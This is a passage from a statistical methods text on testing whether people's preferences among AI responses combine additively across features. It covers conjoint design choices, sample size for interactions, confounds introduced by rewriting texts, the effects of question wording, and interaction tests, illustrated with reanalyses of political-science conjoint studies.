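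Choices can hide interactions completely, though, if the two options always differ in every feature. In the friendliness example, the accurate friendly answer beats the inaccurate plain one by 3 − 0 = 3 points, and the accurate plain answer beats the inaccurate friendly one by 2 − (−1) = 3 points. A sum that gives accuracy 3 points and friendliness 0 predicts both gaps exactly. This happens with any number of yes-or-no features, because a pairwise interaction depends on whether two features match (both present or both absent). Reversing both features doesn't change whether they match, so the interaction adds the same amount to each option and cancels.

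The remedy is to include pairs that share some levels, such as two accurate answers that differ in tone. Sawtooth Software recommends this overlap to anyone looking for interactions.

### Which profiles to show

Suppose a study has five yes-or-no features: accurate (A), friendly (B), brief (C), cites sources (D) and uses headings (E). These combine into 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Showing all 32 lets a researcher estimate every interaction, but half of the information goes to interactions among three or more features, according to the university course notes *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*. A researcher who expects those interactions to be small can show a carefully chosen subset of the profiles instead.

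A typical economical plan uses eight. It takes all eight combinations of A, B and C, includes sources only when A and B match, and includes headings only when A and C match. Each feature is then present in half of the profiles, and every pair of features is balanced. But the plan cannot separate the presence of sources from a match between accuracy and friendliness, because in these eight profiles they always go together. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. All five main effects have this problem:

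| Main effect the study reports | Pairwise interactions mixed into it |
|---|---|
| Accurate (A) | B with D, C with E |
| Friendly (B) | A with D |
| Brief (C) | A with E |
| Cites sources (D) | A with B |
| Uses headings (E) | A with C |

The other four pairwise interactions are aliased with one another. Suppose the person in the friendliness example, who still cares only about accuracy and tone, takes this study. The four profiles with sources have values of 3, 3, 0 and 0, which average 1.5. The four without have values of 2, 2, −1 and −1, which average 0.5. The estimated effect of citing sources is therefore one point, even though this person is indifferent to sources. The additive model also fits perfectly, since accuracy and sources together reproduce all eight values.

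Sixteen of the 32 profiles are enough to avoid this, if they are the ones in which an odd number of features is present: five with one feature, ten with three and one with all five. Any four features then appear in all 16 of their combinations, and those four determine the fifth. Two pairwise interactions involve at most four features, so researchers can always separate their effects. The 16 profiles identify all 16 quantities, which are a constant, 5 main effects and 10 pairwise interactions.

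The smaller design aliases each pairwise interaction with the three-way interaction of the remaining features, and each main effect with a four-way interaction. If a three-way interaction is plausible (friendliness might help only when an answer is both accurate and brief), the study needs all 32 profiles.

Two sets of the same size can differ in which interactions they separate. Another half of the 32 profiles also has 16, but it lets accuracy vary freely and requires each profile to have an even number of the other four features. This half cannot separate the interaction between "friendly" and "brief" from the one between "sources" and "headings", and two other such pairs of interactions have the same problem. The course notes suggest a half like this when one feature's interactions are the most likely to matter, because those interactions are not confused with the interactions of other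 pairs.

Statisticians grade these plans by *resolution*. The eight-profile plan has resolution III, the half with an even number of the last four features has resolution IV, and the half with an odd number of all five features has resolution V. *The FACTEX Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a design program, recommends resolution V where resources allow and warns that resolution III offers no protection against interactions.

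### How many people and how many ratings

Suppose a study spreads N ratings evenly over the four combinations of two features, and that ratings of the same combination have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of a feature is the difference between two averages of N/2 ratings each. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four averages of N/4 ratings each, so its standard error is

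√(4σ²/N + 4σ²/N + 4σ²/N + 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of four takes 4² = 16 times the data. Gelman (2023) explains this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, and also shows how much it depends on the size of the interaction:

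| Effect of a feature in the two conditions | Main effect | Interaction contrast | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

When a feature's effect reverses, the contrast is more than twice its main effect, and the interaction is easier to detect than the main effect. This helps a test of additivity, because reversals are the interactions in a two-by-two table that no rescaling can remove. Mild changes in an effect's strength need larger samples to detect. For this reason, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, according to whether an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens, and how large it is in each condition.

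A study planned to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Finding no significant interaction in such a study is therefore almost no evidence that values add up. Gelman adds that the interactions that do reach significance will look, on average, more than three times their true size.

An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a main effect of 10 points with that probability takes 196 ratings. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes 3,136 ratings, or 196 people who each rate the 16 profiles once.

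Even that is too few if people differ in the interaction itself. Let the contrast vary between people with a standard deviation of τ. If n people give T ratings each, the variance of the average contrast is

τ²/n + 16σ²/(nT).

With τ = 20 points and 16 ratings per person, the study needs 322 people. Doubling the ratings to 32 per person lowers that to 224 people but raises the total number of ratings from 5,152 to 7,168, because extra ratings reduce only the second term. Extra ratings also help detect interactions that cancel out across people, which only repeated ratings from each person can reveal. If friendliness helps accurate answers more than inaccurate ones for half the people and less for the other half, the average contrast can be zero even though nobody's values add up.

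A researcher who doesn't know τ or σ in advance may want to collect data until they have enough. Checking ordinary p-values along the way and stopping at the first significant one produces far too many false discoveries. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) offer a valid alternative, which is to update a measure of evidence after each respondent. If the true effect is zero, this measure has at most about a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so a researcher can check it as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20. In the settings they studied, the chance of stopping early was often above 50 per cent, and the average reduction in sample size was often above 25 per cent.

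They also describe a rule for stopping once the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero. This suits a test of additivity better than stopping at significance, which can only end in rejecting additivity. Under the precision rule, a study can also end with a narrow interval around zero, which is positive evidence that any interaction is small.

### The mix of profiles

If values add up, the main effect of friendliness is the same in any set of profiles; otherwise, it depends on what else the profiles contain. In the friendliness example, a friendly tone is worth +1 in an accurate answer and −1 in an inaccurate one. If a share p of the answers is accurate, its main effect is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The effect is therefore zero in a study with equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate answers, and +0.8 in a study that matches a chatbot whose answers are accurate 90 per cent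 of the time. Both results are correct for their own mix of answers, and the figure will change when a more accurate chatbot comes out.

De la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals gave every level equal probability. They reanalysed one such study, in which 1,583 Americans each chose between ten pairs of imaginary candidates described by 13 features. For candidates to Congress, being a woman changed the chance of being chosen by −0.09 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. De la Cuesta and colleagues then averaged over the characteristics of people who actually sat in Congress. Women were now at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats. (Political scientists call a main effect of this kind an average marginal component effect.)

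One solution is to draw the profiles from the realistic distribution. The other is to show an even mix, estimate the pairwise interactions and reweight the results. De la Cuesta and colleagues find the first more precise for the realistic main effect, but the second is better for testing additivity. If 90 per cent of the answers in a realistic design are accurate, each of the two inaccurate cells gets only 5 per cent of the ratings, and estimating the interaction contrast as precisely as with an even mix takes almost three times as many ratings.

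### Changing one feature of a text

A conjoint study can present an AI response as a list of features ("accurate, friendly, 200 words"), just as it can a car or a candidate. This keeps the features separate, but people then judge a description instead of a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a reason to worry about that difference. It compared what 1,396 people said was important in AI responses with the scores they gave to 29,347 real responses. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority put no detectably greater weight on the text feature chosen to represent it. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher out of 100.

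In real text, changing one feature usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* while measuring what reward models respond to. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant and to change nothing else. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors, not because the first letter had changed.

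They correct for this by rewriting the text twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the second correctly gives an effect of zero, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both in the same way. A study of human raters can use the same idea by putting every version through the rewriter, including those that already have the desired level.

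Reber and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for this method's guarantee: the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the reward must add to that of the other features. Assuming both may be harmless when measuring an average effect. But a test for interactions is meant to find out whether the features' effects add, so assuming the second condition presupposes part of the answer.

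Side effects do not all threaten the test equally. If making an answer friendlier always adds 30 words, and people value each word the same in every answer, the main effect of friendliness is wrong but the interaction contrast is unaffected. Trouble comes when the side effect is uneven:

| | Plain | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate** | 100 words | 110 words |
| **Accurate** | 100 words | 140 words |

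The contrast in length here is 140 − 100 − 110 + 100 = 30 words. If each word is worth 0.02 points, the study will show a 0.6-point interaction between accuracy and friendliness even for people whose values are additive. The researcher should calculate the same contrast for length, reading difficulty and anything else a program can measure, and revise the texts until each contrast is close to zero.

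Some side effects occur only in readers' perceptions. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no relation to the density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a measure of that quality. So a friendly version that is longer may also seem more accurate, and a study that varies a measurable stand-in for accuracy may not change perceived accuracy.

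Asking raters to judge the features doesn't solve the problem because of the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences judgements of particular qualities. A rater who dislikes an answer for its errors may also mark it as less friendly, so the friendliness rating partly reflects the verdict it is supposed to explain. Chen and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because the average judgements of 21 language models on seven qualities were strongly correlated. A halo effect could explain the correlation, but better models may also simply be better at most things. To keep a person's own verdict out of the measurement, Chen and colleagues used judgements from a different half of the participants.

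A conjoint study can do the same in its *manipulation check*, a test of whether the texts differ as intended. One group of people gives the overall verdicts, and other people judge the features, preferably one feature each so that they are less likely to form an overall impression. The check should cover every combination, because a friendly rewrite may seem warm in accurate answers and sarcastic in wrong ones. Writing the 16 profiles for many different prompts also keeps an awkward sentence in one text from being mistaken for an interaction, though twenty prompts require 320 texts.

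### How the question changes the answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested how much the way people are asked for their preferences changes the preferences they express. Subjects learned a delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and the destination earns 50, then compared pairs of short routes. Because all the subjects had learned the same point values, the researchers could study how people turn fixed values into choices.

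A person might favour the route that collects more points, which is a sum over its steps, or the route that departs less from the best possible driving, which the researchers measure as *regret*. These can disagree, as when one route picks up coins while the other heads for the destination but stops short of it. The researchers tried to push people towards each rule and compared them with a control group:

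| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards total points | Shift towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the total or the regret beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

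In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The shifts were small. A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that led to random places, and asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to make people consider where a route was likely to lead. It did not significantly do so, but it significantly moved their answers towards low regret.

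The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, but in most groups all the answers came from nine or ten people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The results for displaying and teaching a rule are still hard to dismiss, because people who have just learned to calculate a total will probably use it.

Tests of additivity could have the same problem. The total in this game adds up steps, not features, but telling people to score accuracy, tone and safety separately and then add the scores would teach them a sum in much the same way. Their verdicts could then satisfy every condition for additivity only because they had followed the instructions. Listing the features beside each answer, as many conjoint studies do, might have a similar but weaker effect.

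A study of people's own values should therefore ask for an overall judgement without a scoring guide, and should say what the judgement is for ("Which answer would you rather receive?"). To test whether the wording matters, a researcher can randomly assign two versions of the question and compare the interaction contrasts. The study must be large, because the difference between two contrasts, each estimated from half the sample, has twice the standard error of a single contrast estimated from the whole sample.

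## Testing the data for interactions

Researchers usually start by fitting an additive model and checking how well it fits. In the friendliness example it fits very well. The four values 0, −1, 2 and 3 average 1, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is (1 + 4 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. If all four answers are equally common, the variance splits exactly into parts:

| Source | Size | Variance | Share |
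|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Main effect d = 3 | d²/4 = 2.25 | 90% |
| Friendliness | Main effect 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Interaction | Contrast c = 2 | c²/16 = 0.25 | 10% |

The 10 per cent that the additive model does not explain is the whole effect of tone. A good fit is weak evidence of additivity because, as the divisors in the table show, an interaction contrast as large as a main effect contributes only a quarter as much variance.

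The shares also depend on the mix of profiles. If 90 per cent of the answers are accurate, accuracy accounts for about 76 per cent of the variance, friendliness for 15 per cent and the interaction for 8 per cent, even though the person's values have not changed. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the mix.

### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists usually summarise a conjoint study by its *average marginal component effects*, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced. In a choice study, this is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one feature changes from level a₀ to level a:

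effect = average of Y(a, B) − Y(a₀, B).

Y is 1 if a person chooses the profile and 0 if not, and B stands for everything else in the task, including the rival profile. The average covers all the people and every value of B, in the proportions the study used. If the study assigned the features independently at random, a researcher can estimate the effect by subtracting one average from another, without assuming anything about how features combine.

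Suppose the person in the friendliness example chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule between random pairs of the four answers. Each answer then has this chance of being chosen:

| | Plain | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate** | 35% | 21% |
| **Accurate** | 65% | 79% |

The average marginal component effect of accuracy is 44 percentage points. Friendliness raises the chance that an accurate answer is chosen by 14 points and lowers it by 14 for an inaccurate one, so its average effect is zero. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

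In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) point out that researchers often take such an interval to mean that a feature does not matter. One of their examples is the 2014 paper, which concluded from a narrow interval that a candidate's income "does not matter much".

### Pairwise terms in a logistic model

The most direct test adds interactions to the model. For a choice between profiles x and y with yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, the model is

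log-odds of choosing x = Σ βⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ) + Σ γⱼₖ(xⱼxₖ − yⱼyₖ).

Each γ is the interaction contrast of one pair of features. In the friendliness example, β is 2 for accuracy and −1 for friendliness, and γ is 2. The researcher fits the model once with every γ fixed at zero and once with them free, then calculates how much higher the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices) is in the second fit. If values add up and the sample is large, twice this increase follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per γ. A result that would be improbably large under that distribution is evidence of interactions. The test treats choices as independent, so if each person makes several choices, the researcher should allow for similarities among that person's answers.

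This approximation fails when the model has too many terms for the data. Ham and colleagues simulated 5,000 responses to profiles whose features, with four levels each, had no effect. They tested whether one feature mattered, either by itself or through a pairwise interaction. A valid test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The logistic model gave one 7 per cent of the time with five other features and 34 per cent of the time with twelve. A model with thirteen such features has 39 terms for main effects and 702 for pairwise interactions, which leaves about seven responses per term.

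### Interactions that do not depend on a baseline

Researchers usually measure an interaction from a baseline profile. If the baseline in the friendliness example is the inaccurate plain answer, the interaction is a bonus of 2 for the accurate friendly answer and zero for the other three. If the baseline is the accurate plain answer, the interaction is a penalty of 2 for the inaccurate friendly answer. Both describe the same four values. The choice of baseline matters little in a two-by-two table, but with more levels it can change which combinations appear to interact most. Many features, such as religion or occupation, have no natural baseline.

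Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, avoid this with the *average marginal interaction effect*. It is the effect of changing two features together, minus the main effect of each:

π = average of [Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b₀)] − main effect of A − main effect of B.

For example, replacing an inaccurate friendly answer with an accurate friendly one adds 4 points. The main effect of accuracy is 3 and the tone is unchanged, so the interaction effect is 1. The best-fitting sum is half a point too high for the inaccurate answer and half a point too low for the accurate one, and the interaction effect is the difference between these errors. A new baseline shifts all the interaction effects by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. The interaction effects still depend on the mix of profiles, because main effects do. They are all zero exactly when all the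 conventional contrasts are zero, so one joint test covers both.

Egami and Imai applied the method to an experiment by Elizabeth Carlson, in which 544 Ugandan villagers chose between imaginary presidential candidates. Sharing the voter's ethnicity raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 5.3 percentage points on average. It added 10.7 points for a member of parliament with a good record, but almost nothing for one without. Carlson had tested for this interaction, but Egami and Imai also found one that Carlson had not discussed. Promising better education instead of jobs added 2.3 points on average, but made no difference for politicians without a good record.

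The study had 84 possible profiles and only three choices per person, so the researchers assumed that no three features interact and used a penalty that merges levels with similar effects. Because standard p-values are not available after such merging, they refitted the model to 5,000 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each interaction stayed in the model. The interaction between ethnicity and record stayed in every time.

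### A flexible model against an additive one

Pairwise terms cannot represent an interaction among three features. A more general test is to see whether a flexible model predicts new answers better than an additive one does:

1. Set aside a fifth of the people, with all their answers.
2. Fit both models to everyone else. The flexible one could be a neural network or a set of decision trees.
3. Calculate how much more probable the flexible model makes the answers of the people set aside. Call this gain, in log-likelihood, G.
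4. Use the fitted additive model to generate an artificial choice for every pair in the study, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on these choices. Do this 999 times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of artificial gains at least as large as G) / 1,000.

Values add up in the artificial data by construction, so the gains computed from those data show how large G could be by chance. Comparing G with these gains replaces the chi-squared approximation that failed in the simulations by Ham and colleagues. The test still treats the fitted additive model as the true one, so the p-value is approximate.

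The test will miss some real interactions, because a flexible model trained on too little data often predicts worse than an additive one even when the features interact. It can also reject additivity for the wrong reason if the additive model gives everyone the same part-worths. The artificial people will then all agree with one another, and the flexible model may do better on the real data only because real people differ.

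### Testing whether a feature matters at all

Ham and colleagues ask a different question: does a feature affect choices in any way, given the other features? Their *conditional randomization test* uses the fact that the researcher assigned the levels at random. To test tone, for example:

1. Calculate a statistic that measures how strongly the choices depend on tone.
2. Draw a new tone for every profile by the same random procedure the study used, leaving the choices and all other features alone.
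3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat many times. Ham and colleagues used 2,000 draws.
4. The p-value is the proportion of all the statistics, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

If tone makes no difference to anyone, the real tones are one more random draw, and the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank. So the test is valid for any sample size and any statistic, and a badly chosen statistic only makes real effects harder to detect.

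Their statistic comes from HierNet, a logistic model that includes all pairwise interactions but shrinks the weak ones towards zero. The statistic adds up the squares of the terms that involve the feature of interest. HierNet limits the size of an interaction according to the main effects of its features, so it would miss an interaction between two features that have no main effects. In the friendliness example, accuracy has a large enough main effect for HierNet to find the interaction. In simulations with 3,000 choices, where interactions accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance, the test detected the feature about 20 percentage points more often than a test of the feature's average marginal component effect. When there were no interactions, it detected the feature about 3 points less often.

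They then reanalysed a study in which 1,396 Americans each chose between five pairs of imaginary immigrants described by nine features. The original authors had found little evidence of a penalty for Mexicans. Ham and colleagues tested whether people treated Mexican and European immigrants differently in any way:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Average marginal component effect | 0.27 |
| Randomization test, main effects only | 0.082 |
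| Randomization test with interactions | 0.042 |
| The same, adding each person's ethnocentrism | 0.019 |

Ethnocentrism here is how much more warmly people rate their own group than other groups. The study measured it for only 1,135 of the participants. In the test without ethnocentrism, the largest interactions were between country of origin and education, and between country of origin and previous trips to the United States, which could include illegal entry. This is moderate evidence that origin matters to some people, but weaker evidence of interactions, because much of the fall from 0.27 came before the statistic included interactions, and the step from 0.082 to 0.042 is small.

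Ham and colleagues then applied their test to the study of candidates for Congress that de la Cuesta and colleagues had reweighted, in which gender had almost no main effect. They first used the study's presidential candidates to find which feature interacted most with gender. It was party (p = 0.0049), so they gave the interaction between gender and party extra emphasis in the test statistic for Congress. The p-value for gender was then 0.026 in their table and 0.029 in their text. The p-value for the average marginal component effect was 0.93 in the table and 0.89 in the text. A regression that tests gender together with its interaction with party had a p-value of 0.40 in both.

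These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, but the result is fragile. The p-value rose to 0.078 when they gave the extra prominence to the runner-up, the candidate's position on abortion. It was 0.15 when the statistic included only the interaction with party.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the feature has no effect, so rejecting it is not evidence against additivity. The hypothesis is also false for someone who cares about tone and whose values are perfectly additive. Redrawing a feature's levels removes its main effect along with its interactions, so the procedure cannot test for interactions alone.

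The test becomes informative about interactions when the feature also has a precisely estimated main effect near zero. The feature then matters, but not on average, so its effect must vary. If the effect varies with the other features, values don't add up. But it may vary only between people. If half of voters prefer women and half prefer men, each voter's values can still be additive. In the immigration study, the largest interaction in the final test was with the participants' ethnocentrism. The evidence from the gender study is closer to a violation, because the two largest interactions both involved the candidate's gender and party, along with the voter's party in one and the voter's interest in politics in the other.

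### Probabilities that do not add up

A test for interactions also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose accuracy and friendliness each add 2 to the log-odds that a person chooses an answer over some fixed alternative:

| Answer | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, plain | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate, friendly | 2 | 0.88 |
| Accurate, plain | 2 | 0.88 |
| Accurate, friendly | 4 | 0.98 |

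The contrast in log-odds is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the scores add up exactly. But the contrast in probabilities is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. Friendliness appears to add 38 percentage points when an answer is inaccurate and only 10 when it is accurate, because a probability cannot rise above 1. This is a removable interaction, but a researcher who analyses probabilities may report it as a fact about people's values.

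Average marginal component effects and Egami and Imai's analysis of the Ugandan choices both use probabilities. The distortion this causes is small when the probabilities stay near one half, where the logistic curve is almost straight. It could explain the Ugandan result only if voters almost never, or almost always, chose members of parliament without a good record. Working in log-odds removes the distortion if people's errors follow the logistic curve, which is an assumption.

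Choices can also show interactions between the two profiles in a pair. For example, a friendly tone might help an answer only when the other answer is curt. Ham and colleagues include terms for these interactions in their statistic. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds of a choice are one profile's score minus the other's, so a feature of one profile can't change the effect of a feature of the other. If the choices do show such an interaction, people are not giving each profile a score of its own, which is a more basic problem than a failure of additivity.

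### Differences between people

Averaging over people can hide interactions. Suppose Ana has the values in the friendliness example, while Ben likes a friendly tone in an inaccurate answer, because it softens the disappointment, but finds it distracting in an accurate one.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, friendly | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate, plain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
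| Accurate, friendly | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ana's interaction contrast is 2 and Ben's is −2, so the average contrast is zero.

Pooled choices can also show an interaction that nobody has. Suppose each person compares the four answers with one standard answer, which they value the same as the inaccurate plain one. For half the people, accuracy adds 4 to the log-odds of choosing an answer and friendliness adds 2. The other half do not care about accuracy, and for them friendliness subtracts 1. Everyone's values are additive, but their chances of choosing each answer combine like this:

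| Answer | People who like friendliness | People who dislike it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, plain | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inaccurate, friendly | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| Accurate, plain | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Accurate, friendly | 99.8% | 27% | 63% |

In the pooled data, friendliness helps inaccurate answers and hurts accurate ones. No rescaling can remove this reversal. It appears because people who like friendliness already choose almost every accurate answer, so their preference can only affect how often they choose inaccurate ones. Averaging ratings does not create such a reversal if each person's ratings are additive, because the average of additive tables is also additive.

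The solution is to collect several answers from each person and fit a *hierarchical model*, which gives each person their own part-worths and interaction contrasts. The model estimates the mean and spread of each contrast across people. If the spread is clearly above zero, some people's values do not add up, even if the mean is zero.

*How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments* (2024) offers a machine-learning method for finding how a feature's effect varies and which people differ. The method could separate people who like friendliness from people who dislike it. But such a difference in a main effect does not show that anyone's values depend on a combination of features.

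Pooling data from several countries can hide differences between them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and international or national rules. In the pooled data, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points and international rules to national ones by about 3. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. Respondents overall also preferred government control, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Interactions could also cancel out in pooled data if they run in opposite directions in different countries.

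### Hundreds of pairs

A study with 32 features has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs to test. If no features interact, a 5 per cent threshold will still produce about 25 significant interactions. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives below 5 per cent. But an interaction must then be 4.7 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.8, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes almost three times as much data. A researcher who only wants to know whether values add up can avoid the correction by testing all the interactions jointly, or by comparing how well an additive and a flexible model predict new answers. The researcher needs separate tests only to find out which features interact.

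Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, compared six ways of finding interactions in simulated data. In each simulation, 2,000 artificial people chose between eight pairs of immigrants and picked the one they valued less 15 per cent of the time. The interactions were between an immigrant's features and the context of the question or the group a person belonged to, but searching for interactions between two features raises the same statistical problem. The table ranks the methods when between half and four-fifths of the possible interactions were absent, with 1 for the fewest errors:

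| Method | False positives | Missed interactions |
|---|---|---|
| LassoPlus, a Bayesian model that favours few effects | 1 | 5 |
| Linear regression with Bonferroni correction | 2 | 4 |
| Neural network designed by Wang and colleagues | 3 | 3 |
| HierNet | 4 | 6 |
| Linear regression with estimates shrunk towards zero | 5 | 2 |
| Linear regression without correction | 6 | 1 |

Apart from HierNet, the methods with fewer false positives missed more real interactions. Wang and colleagues judged that the Bonferroni correction and their own network balanced the two kinds of error best. When 95 per cent of the interactions were absent, most methods produced few false positives, but all of them missed more of the real ones. These results probably overstate how well the methods work, since the simulations left out interactions close to zero, which are the hardest to find.

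HierNet missed the most interactions even though it was one of the two best methods at predicting new choices. A model can therefore predict well without identifying which features interact.

### How large the interactions could be

A non-significant interaction may still be large. Suppose 400 people each rate one of the four answers on a 100-point scale, and ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 25. The estimated main effects are 30 points for accuracy and 0 for friendliness, and the interaction contrast is 8. The standard error of the contrast is 4 × 25/√400 = 5, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 18 and the interaction is not significant. But if the true contrast is 18, friendliness adds 9 points to an accurate answer and subtracts 9 from an inaccurate one. So the study can't rule out a reversal almost as strong, relative to the effect of accuracy, as the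 one in the friendliness example.

The interaction's share of the *explainable variance* is a more informative measure. Explainable variance is the variance the features could account for if the ratings contained no noise. The share is c²/(4d² + c²), where c is the contrast and d is the main effect of accuracy. If we treat d as known, the interval for the share runs from 0 to about 8 per cent. That is not reassuring, since 10 per cent was enough to contain the whole effect of tone in the friendliness example. Suppose instead that 6,400 people take part and the estimated contrast is 1. The interval for the contrast then runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, and the share is at most 0.3 per cent. That is positive evidence that a sum describes these average ratings well.

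Squaring a noisy estimate makes it too large on average, so estimating the share for many pairs requires a correction. If 6,400 people rated profiles with 32 features and only accuracy affected their ratings, adding up the 496 squared contrasts would give an interaction share of about 18 per cent of the explainable variance, when the true share is zero. Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared contrast removes this bias.

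For choices, the comparable quantity is the *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy any model could reach given that people are inconsistent. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question twice. If people pick the option they like less 15 per cent of the time, independently each time, they will repeat their answer 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of the time, and no model can be expected to predict more than 85 per cent of their choices. An additive model that predicts 80 per cent of new choices has achieved 30 of the 35 percentage points available above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Interactions, and any differences between people that the model leaves out, can account for at most the remaining 5 points. Researchers can calculate an interval for these figures by resampling the people in the study.

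No model can predict random errors, so accuracy above the ceiling is a warning sign. Wang and colleagues report that their network exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on new choices in simulations with a 15 per cent error rate. They interpret this as success at filtering out the noise, but a more likely explanation is a flaw in how they built or scored the test data.

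## What ratings by consumers and experts show

Since the 1950s, researchers have mostly studied how people combine features by fitting a weighted sum to their ratings and checking how well it predicts. These sums have predicted well for shoppers, clinicians and admissions committees. But a sum can predict well even when people are not adding, and several of these studies also found interactions between features.

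### Linear models of expert judges

A *linear model of a judge* is a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own past verdicts. In a 1974 review, the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared such models with the judges they came from, to see which predicted the true outcome better. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports these average correlations with the outcome:

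| Task | Judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Predicting students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Predicting students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Predicting how faculty will rate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

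In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from their scores on a personality test. In the last task, people learned to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula.

The linear model beat the judges in every row. If the judges gained anything by doing more than adding, they lost more through inconsistency. But random weights with the right signs did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better, so the models' success does not depend on capturing how the judges think.

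Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing features and scoring them so that a higher score on each predicts a better outcome, whatever the scores on the others. When that holds, very different positive weights give similar totals. For two uncorrelated features with equal variance, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of .80, even though each gives a different feature twice the weight of the other.

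These correlations are with outcomes, but testing additivity requires measuring how well a sum reproduces the judges' own verdicts. Dawes reports that linear models have been extremely successful at this too, again where each feature always works in the same direction. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, reports that in earlier research linear models approximated people's judgements well in a wide variety of situations, and evidence for nonlinear strategies was rare.

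### A product that looks like a sum

Suppose a person values an answer at its accuracy multiplied by its relevance. Both have scores from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common. Write accuracy as 3 + a and relevance as 3 + r, so that a and r run from −2 to 2. Then

value = (3 + a)(3 + r) = 9 + 3a + 3r + ar.

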